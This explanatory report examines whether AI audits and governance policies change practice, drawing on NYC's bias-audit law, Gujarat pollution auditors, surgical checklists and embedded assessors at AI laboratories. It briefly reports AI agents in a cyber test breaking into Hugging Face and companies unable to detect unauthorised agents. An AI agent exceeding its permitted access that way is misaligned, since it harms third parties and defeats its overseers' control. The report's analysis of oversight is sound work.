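The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is responsible for inspections. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work on Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

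DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real and include the one DCWP found, DCWP missed 94% of them. But the staff described them only as potential violations, and some might be lawful. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these audits for employers, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.

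The city had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so it couldn't find any company that used a tool without publishing an audit, the most basic violation of the law.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, and few people complained. Applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether it needed an audit. Those who tried to complain often failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

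DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those were probably the changes most likely to uncover silent employers.

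The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that in a speech around the start of October 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale now advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, and it is unclear how much of the new effort has gone into Local Law 144.

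### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better inspectors can remedy bad audits, and so can changing auditors' incentives. The best evidence on incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

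Everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

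1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

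The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a report. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully when the plant could not choose or pay them, so it is unlikely that the new rules only attracted more honest auditors.

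About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Raising the fee also does little if nobody checks the work, because the plant can still pay the auditor on the side.

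### What carries over to AI

The New York arrangement resembles the old one in Gujarat. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor can expect more work, and the law relies on a definition of independence to keep the auditor honest. Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on a definition, though none of this proves that auditors of hiring tools falsify results. The published results could equally be good because employers withhold the bad ones.

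A city could copy most of the experiment. Employers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the city would assign auditors from a list, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the audits. Assuming that a repeat always exposes a false result, an auditor who falsified five audits in a year would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once, which would make losing a place on the list a serious threat.

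Repeating an audit could be easier for AI than for pollution. Emissions vary from day to day, but a simple CV scorer will give the same scores to the same CVs, so two honest auditors should get identical ratios if the employer keeps the data and the version of the scorer used in the first audit. A chatbot's answers vary, so the second auditor could only check whether the results were similar.

The plants' response is harder to reproduce. Gujarat had a legal limit on pollution, and its regulator imposed the harshest penalties, up to cutting off electricity, on plants far above the limit. For a dirty plant, cleaning up was therefore often cheaper than the penalties a truthful audit could bring. Local Law 144 sets no penalty for an audit that truthfully reports a ratio of 0.50. Better auditors alone would give the public more accurate numbers, but might also make employers even more eager to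 avoid the audit.

The method fits the leading AI laboratories less well. Only a handful of organisations can judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon or take over AI research, so there is barely a list of assessors to draw from, and there is no agreed measurement to repeat. The lesson about timing still applies. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their cleaning equipment just for that day. An AI company can likewise improve its practices for a short visit, but would find that harder to keep up for an assessor who works in the building for months.

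### Assessors inside the laboratories

Two of the laboratories began to allow this in 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The comparison slightly overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have a regulator's power, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

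In its findings of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated in its August risk report how much its AI research was accelerating. METR separately estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. An outsider without this kind of access could not have discovered the understatement from the August report, because the evidence was inside the company.

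Most of that evidence still exists. Anthropic redacted the bulk of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, since they could copy whatever was shown to accelerate research. But readers who rely on METR's conclusion must trust its judgement about the data. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without anyone publishing the details, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the readings.

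OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as "embedded assessors". They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope of their work can matter more than the right to publish, as it did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Assessors can point out a gap in the scope only if their agreement lets them describe what they were not allowed to see.

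### Duties to keep a promise and hire an auditor

Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so a company that skips a test its framework requires breaks the law. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which gives these developers a reason to care what an assessor finds.

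The developer still writes the framework, and precise promises are easier to break than vague ones. An auditor can use timesheets to check the promise "We will not release a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to bypass its safeguards", but "We will test safeguards appropriately before release" is nearly impossible to violate. A cautious lawyer will prefer the second promise, so the duty to comply could make frameworks vaguer unless customers, investors or regulators insist on detail.

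SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general must learn of violations from incident reports, published documents and employees who come forward. The law protects some of these employees, but people inside a company may not know that a test was skipped.

A federal initiative may fill part of this gap. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September, so a company that misses the deadline may not face a penalty.

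Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards are issued, each auditor will have to measure its client against the client's own policy or against criteria the two negotiate. The companies will also choose their auditors and presumably pay them, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. The standards could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a second firm to repeat a sample of each auditor's work, and by letting auditors publish their main findings without the company's consent.

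## Do checklists change results or only paperwork?

A checklist can help busy people complete steps they know but would otherwise forget. It can also make an organisation look careful while its staff work exactly as before. This is compliance theatre, which satisfies a requirement's wording and shows diligence without reducing the risk the requirement was written for. Completed forms look the same in both cases, so somebody has to measure the harm with and without the checklist to tell them apart. Hardly anyone has done this for AI development policies, but hospitals have done it many times for surgery.

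### Deaths after surgery in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a World Health Organization checklist in eight cities, from Toronto and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity and whether the patient received the antibiotic within the past hour. Others require people to talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

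The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The share who received all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. The list did get people to take steps they had been leaving out, although more than four in ten patients still missed at least one.

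The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. It also rests on fairly few deaths, about 56 before and 32 after. In the four richer hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide checklist programmes by the time the study appeared, according to Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

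### Ontario's mandate

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

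This result doesn't prove that the checklist did nothing, though people often cite it that way. The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That makes a halving of deaths, like the one in the eight hospitals, very unlikely, but it fits a reduction of a tenth quite well. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, more than 60 patients survived in those three months who would otherwise have died.

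One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's hospitals were already good. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a before-and-after study at a Chilean teaching hospital, found almost 30% lower odds of death with the checklist and suggests that it may help most where standards still have room to improve. The 2009 study's weaker result in richer hospitals also fits this explanation.

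Another possible explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, which Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, found hard to believe in an editorial published with the study. Such reports have been very wrong elsewhere. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose own records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. The teams carried out an average of four of its 13 checks, and no team carried out all of them.

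The way a hospital introduces the checklist also seems to matter. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina, based on the view that surgical teams had to change their behaviour. Each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the 30-day death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it are probably better run than the rest, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement.

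Other results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes two in which patients did worse after the checklist was introduced or after efforts to improve its use. Neither adjusted for how ill the patients were, and one had only 760 patients, so a few deaths could have changed its result. Studies that link better adherence to fewer deaths are hard to interpret because the team may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is also more likely to die.

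Two studies address some of these weaknesses. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises work by Ramsay and colleagues on all acute hospitals in Scotland from 2000 to 2014. They linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients and saw no similar trend among other patients, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to different surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

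On balance, the surgical checklist probably saves lives when teams actually go through it. A rule that only requires hospitals to report using it may lead to more reports but do little for patients.

### Why AI projects are harder

Surgery is nearly the best case for a checklist. Researchers already knew that an antibiotic given at the right time prevents infections, so staff only needed a reminder to give it. "Test the system for bias" is a much less specific instruction. A team can run the test on schedule and still choose the wrong measure of bias or the wrong limit for how much is acceptable.

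Surgical teams and AI teams also have different incentives. Nobody in an operating room gains if the patient gets the wrong antibiotic, and the check takes seconds. An honest answer on an impact assessment can set an AI product team back three months, so the team may prefer not to know the answer, which is a different problem from a surgical team that may forget a step.

Harm from AI is also harder to count. Hospitals record deaths, and a surgeon who performs 300 operations a year will see many outcomes. A rejected job applicant doesn't appear in the hiring tool's incident log, and a company may launch only a few comparable tools in a year. If reported incidents fall after a company adopts a policy, its products may have become safer, or its staff may have stopped looking for problems.

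Finally, a surgical team completes the list together with the patient present, whereas engineers may fill in an AI form that a reviewer in another city reads two weeks later. The surgical results therefore show that a short list of well-understood steps can change outcomes, but they are weak evidence that a long policy requiring many judgement calls will do the same.

### What practitioners tell researchers

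*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI. It reviews 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of people doing responsible AI work in companies. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two.

The review left out research that evaluates tools without studying practitioners, so those two are not all the experiments in the field. But most of the evidence the review covers is what employees told researchers about their own work. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and they may be reluctant to admit that nobody follows the policy. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

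Subject to those limits, the studies describe a real change. In the early ones, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal, and some discovered biases by accident or discussed them only informally. In studies from 2023 onwards, more practitioners described established procedures, and some developers tested for fairness out of habit. Documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they too reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence than comparing different people in different years, but this evidence still concerns attitudes more than results.

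The work is more routine, but many people who do it lack the skills. More than 120 of the studies found gaps in expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave the work too little priority compared with other AI development. Some practitioners could not explain the difference between common fairness measures. In one study, many ran every measure in a software toolkit, then chose which ones to use to argue that their model was fair. In another, people tried to remove sex bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, but a model can still learn the same pattern from other data.

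In all these cases, a reviewer could truthfully record that the team had tested for bias. The review found a similar pattern in finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply. Companies there often formally required fairness testing, but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it.

Deng and colleagues include five researchers from Microsoft, which has an interest in defending its own policy, but much of what they report is unflattering to companies. The larger problem is that interviews cannot measure how many applicants a policy has saved from rejection or how many customers it has kept from being misled.

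A large company could run the missing experiment by introducing a new requirement for a random half of its products first and counting serious incidents in both halves over the next six months. If 5% of products normally caused a serious incident and the requirement cut that to 2.5%, the company would need about 900 products in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have 1,800 products to compare, but Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through pre-release review in the year to June 2026. Any company running the experiment would have to look equally hard for incidents in both halves, because otherwise the products with better monitoring would appear more dangerous.

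### Fairness checklists written with their users

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) studied what a useful AI checklist would look like. Forty-eight practitioners from 12 technology companies helped them rewrite a draft over several rounds. The resulting list covers a product from the first idea to later updates. Many items call for team discussion, such as about who might be harmed, and cannot be answered with a yes or no.

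Like critics of checklists, the practitioners feared that a list would reduce fairness to a set of boxes for a hurried team to tick. They wanted it to fit into their existing processes so that it would not add work just before a launch. They also thought it could help individual employees who had been raising fairness concerns on their own time, by making that work part of their job.

This study helped design a checklist but did not test whether products became fairer. Four years later, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the list to their own products. The practitioners had to work out what each general item meant for a particular system, which took time and led to arguments about who should decide. The discussions could give colleagues a shared vocabulary for fairness, but it was often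 unclear who owned the adapted list and would be accountable for it.

Teams can make a checklist more useful by adapting it to their work. An item about "affected groups" means little to a team building a hiring tool until somebody changes it to "applicants with a career gap". But a team that is allowed to rewrite items might also delete the awkward ones. A company could let teams add detail freely but require an outside reviewer's consent before they remove anything.

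### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists studied the gap between rules and practice long before companies wrote AI policies. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as departments, plans and evaluation procedures, because outsiders expect them. These structures make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money, staff and customers, but they may fit its daily work badly. The organisation can avoid this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice. Managers avoid close inspection and assume everyone is acting in good faith.

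A policy can exist only on paper without anyone lying. For example, a bank might buy a hiring tool only from a vendor with a responsible AI policy. The vendor writes a sensible policy, the bank's purchasing department files it, and the product team keeps its old schedule. Everyone has done their job, but nobody has checked whether the policy affects the tool.

Edelman (1992) applied similar ideas to US discrimination law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, using data on 346 organisations. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not clearly define what employers had to do, and enforcement was weak. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules as visible signs of attention to the law. She called such structures symbolic. They could change how a workplace treated people, but their existence did not show that they had. Employers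 also helped decide what compliance meant, because courts and other employers came to see these offices and rules as the normal way to obey the law.

Her explanation fits AI policies well, perhaps better than Meyer and Rowan's. Vague duties, attention to procedure and weak enforcement all appear in New York City's bias audit law, which requires an audit but no particular result, and in a company policy that directs teams to "address fairness risks" but requires only a document.

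A policy can work under either theory. Deng and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI companies often described decoupling, while recent ones report stricter internal rules, mandatory checklists and oversight boards. These changes could be signs that policy and practice are moving closer together, or they could be more elaborate structures of the kind Edelman described. Only someone who inspects the projects could tell which.

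### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026) explain the same gap with a mathematical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a company can rationally choose to look compliant and do too little about harm, even if its staff follow every written rule.

The model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that uses it. The vendor first chooses how much evidence about the system to make available (t) and how much to spend on making it safer (e). The customer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it (m). If harm follows and somebody has usable evidence, a regulator can penalise the vendor. The chances of harm and of usable evidence are:

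chance of harm = θ − e

chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Here θ is the chance of harm if the vendor does nothing, and α and β set how much documentation and monitoring, respectively, add to the chance of evidence. Customers buy only if t reaches a minimum level, such as a certificate or a set of documents. Providing more costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely without increasing sales, so the vendor provides exactly the minimum.

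Its spending on safety depends on the risk of being caught:

e = (size of the penalty ÷ cost of safety work) × (H + Δ)

H is the pressure that comes from the vendor's own documents and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. If switching vendors is expensive, the customer has less reason to monitor, because it can do little with what it learns. H then falls, and the vendor spends less on safety even though its paperwork has not changed.

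In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the documentation requirement is the same in every row.

| Situation | Switching cost | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tied to the vendor | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Customer can switch more easily | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier switching and strong audits | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the same model, documentation lowers the chance of harm from 60% to 42% even without customer monitoring or independent audits. Raising the documentation requirement from 0.2 to 0.5 on the model's scale lowers it further, to 21%. Paperwork reduces harm here because it creates evidence that can lead to a penalty. If the penalty were zero, the vendor would spend nothing on safety, however thorough its documents were.

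This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The vendor cares about harm only because of penalties, which leaves out engineers who want to build a decent product. Customers check only whether the documents reach the minimum and never pay more for a safer system. There is one vendor, everyone knows the level of risk, and the game is played once, so a bad reputation has no later consequences. A vendor that expected to lose customers after a scandal would presumably do more to prevent harm.

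Burnat and Davidson acknowledge most of these limits and describe the numbers as an illustration. They also warn that audits can become proxy compliance, since the auditor and the company may both benefit from looking rigorous. Their definition is broad, covering any vendor that meets the minimum but does even slightly less safety work than would be best for society. The model shows that good paperwork and serious harm can occur together without anyone breaking a rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

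### A survey of 202 decision-makers

A September 2026 survey by EY (2026) offers a rough comparison with these theories. EY's own summary is that companies are deploying AI quickly while "their process and controls are not keeping pace". Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports the main figures, which come from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion:

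- 98% had a formal AI governance policy.
- 47% acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline.
- 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.
- 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
- Among organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems.

At least 45% of the respondents must have had both a policy and a known bypass, because 98% and 47% add up to 145%. This suggests decoupling but does not establish it, because decoupling is a lasting gap and the figure does not show how often the bypasses happened. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, words the finding slightly differently, as decision-makers who know that their organisation has bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster. On either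 wording, a company that skipped one review in 200 counts the same as one that skips most of them. As in EY's February poll, the figure also leaves out anything the respondents did not know about.

The survey cannot show whether having a policy reduces incidents, because only about four of the 202 respondents had no policy, far too few for a comparison. Comparing incidents at companies that had bypassed their process with incidents at those that had not would be more useful, although riskier companies might be more likely both to bypass their process and to have incidents.

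The 92% figure is the survey's best evidence that a check can do more than produce paperwork. According to Neely, the reviews also changed decisions about deployment. This fits the idea that a real examination finds things people would otherwise miss. But companies may send their most troubled projects for review, and reviewers who are paid to look for problems will usually find some. A "problem" could also be anything from a biased hiring tool to a missing date on a form.

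EY sells such reviews, so it benefits from the result that most favours formal assurance. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey for the firm, and McLain is a deputy leader of its AI assurance work in the Americas. The figures may still be accurate, but EY's interest in them is a good reason to find out, before relying on them, how the survey defined a problem and how many launches companies delayed or cancelled.

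Other surveys by advisory firms also describe companies whose practice lags behind their policies. In Grant Thornton's survey of early 2026, 78% of senior US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Full confidence is a demanding standard, but these leaders have reason to think well of their own companies. In a later survey of 1,754 leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said AI agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

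### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. These were separate from the commitments of September 2026. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures.

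The average company scored just over half, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can verify a promise, and a company could improve its score just by publishing more. Burnat and Davidson read the results as a sign of partial compliance and of reporting that serves as marketing. That is plausible, but the scores are equally consistent with companies that did the work and never described it. Some may have had excellent security and kept quiet about it as a sensible precaution.

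A high score doesn't guarantee good practice either. OpenAI disclosed the most, and in July 2026 its staff let a cyber test continue after several warnings until the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is only one incident, and a developer with more capable models has more opportunities for such failures. Still, anyone who used the 2025 scores to predict which company would have the year's best-known safety failure would have picked a different one.

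### What written rules can do anyway

Even a policy adopted for show can be useful to employees. Suppose a junior data scientist thinks the hiring tool treats women unfairly because it shows a gap of seven points. If the company has set a written limit of five, she only has to point that out, rather than persuade a vice president that seven is too large. OpenAI's testers had no such criterion in April 2025, when some felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. Practitioners in the 2020 checklist study hoped a list would help employees raise such concerns, although it works only if people can object without risking their jobs.

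Written rules also leave evidence. If a rejected applicant sues, her lawyer can ask for the test report and use it to show that the company knew it had missed its own limit. That risk may persuade an executive to delay a launch, but it may also lead the company to write down fewer limits, much as some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then chose not to publish them.

Courts can also give the paperwork too much credit. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked. An AI policy could protect a company in the same way, unless judges ask for the test results as well as the policy.

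The best evidence that formal structures can change practice comes from the kind of workplace programmes that Edelman studied. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, matched the employment practices of 708 US workplaces with federal data on their staff from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Workplaces made broader gains when they made someone responsible for the result, for example by appointing a full-time member of staff or a committee to oversee progress. Training also worked better in those workplaces.

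These were not randomised experiments, and employers that appointed such staff may have been more committed from the start. But the researchers measured who became a manager, which is much closer to an outcome than anything in the interviews with AI practitioners. For the hiring tool, the equivalent of such staff would be a named person with the authority and budget to close the seven-point gap, and whose job includes doing so.
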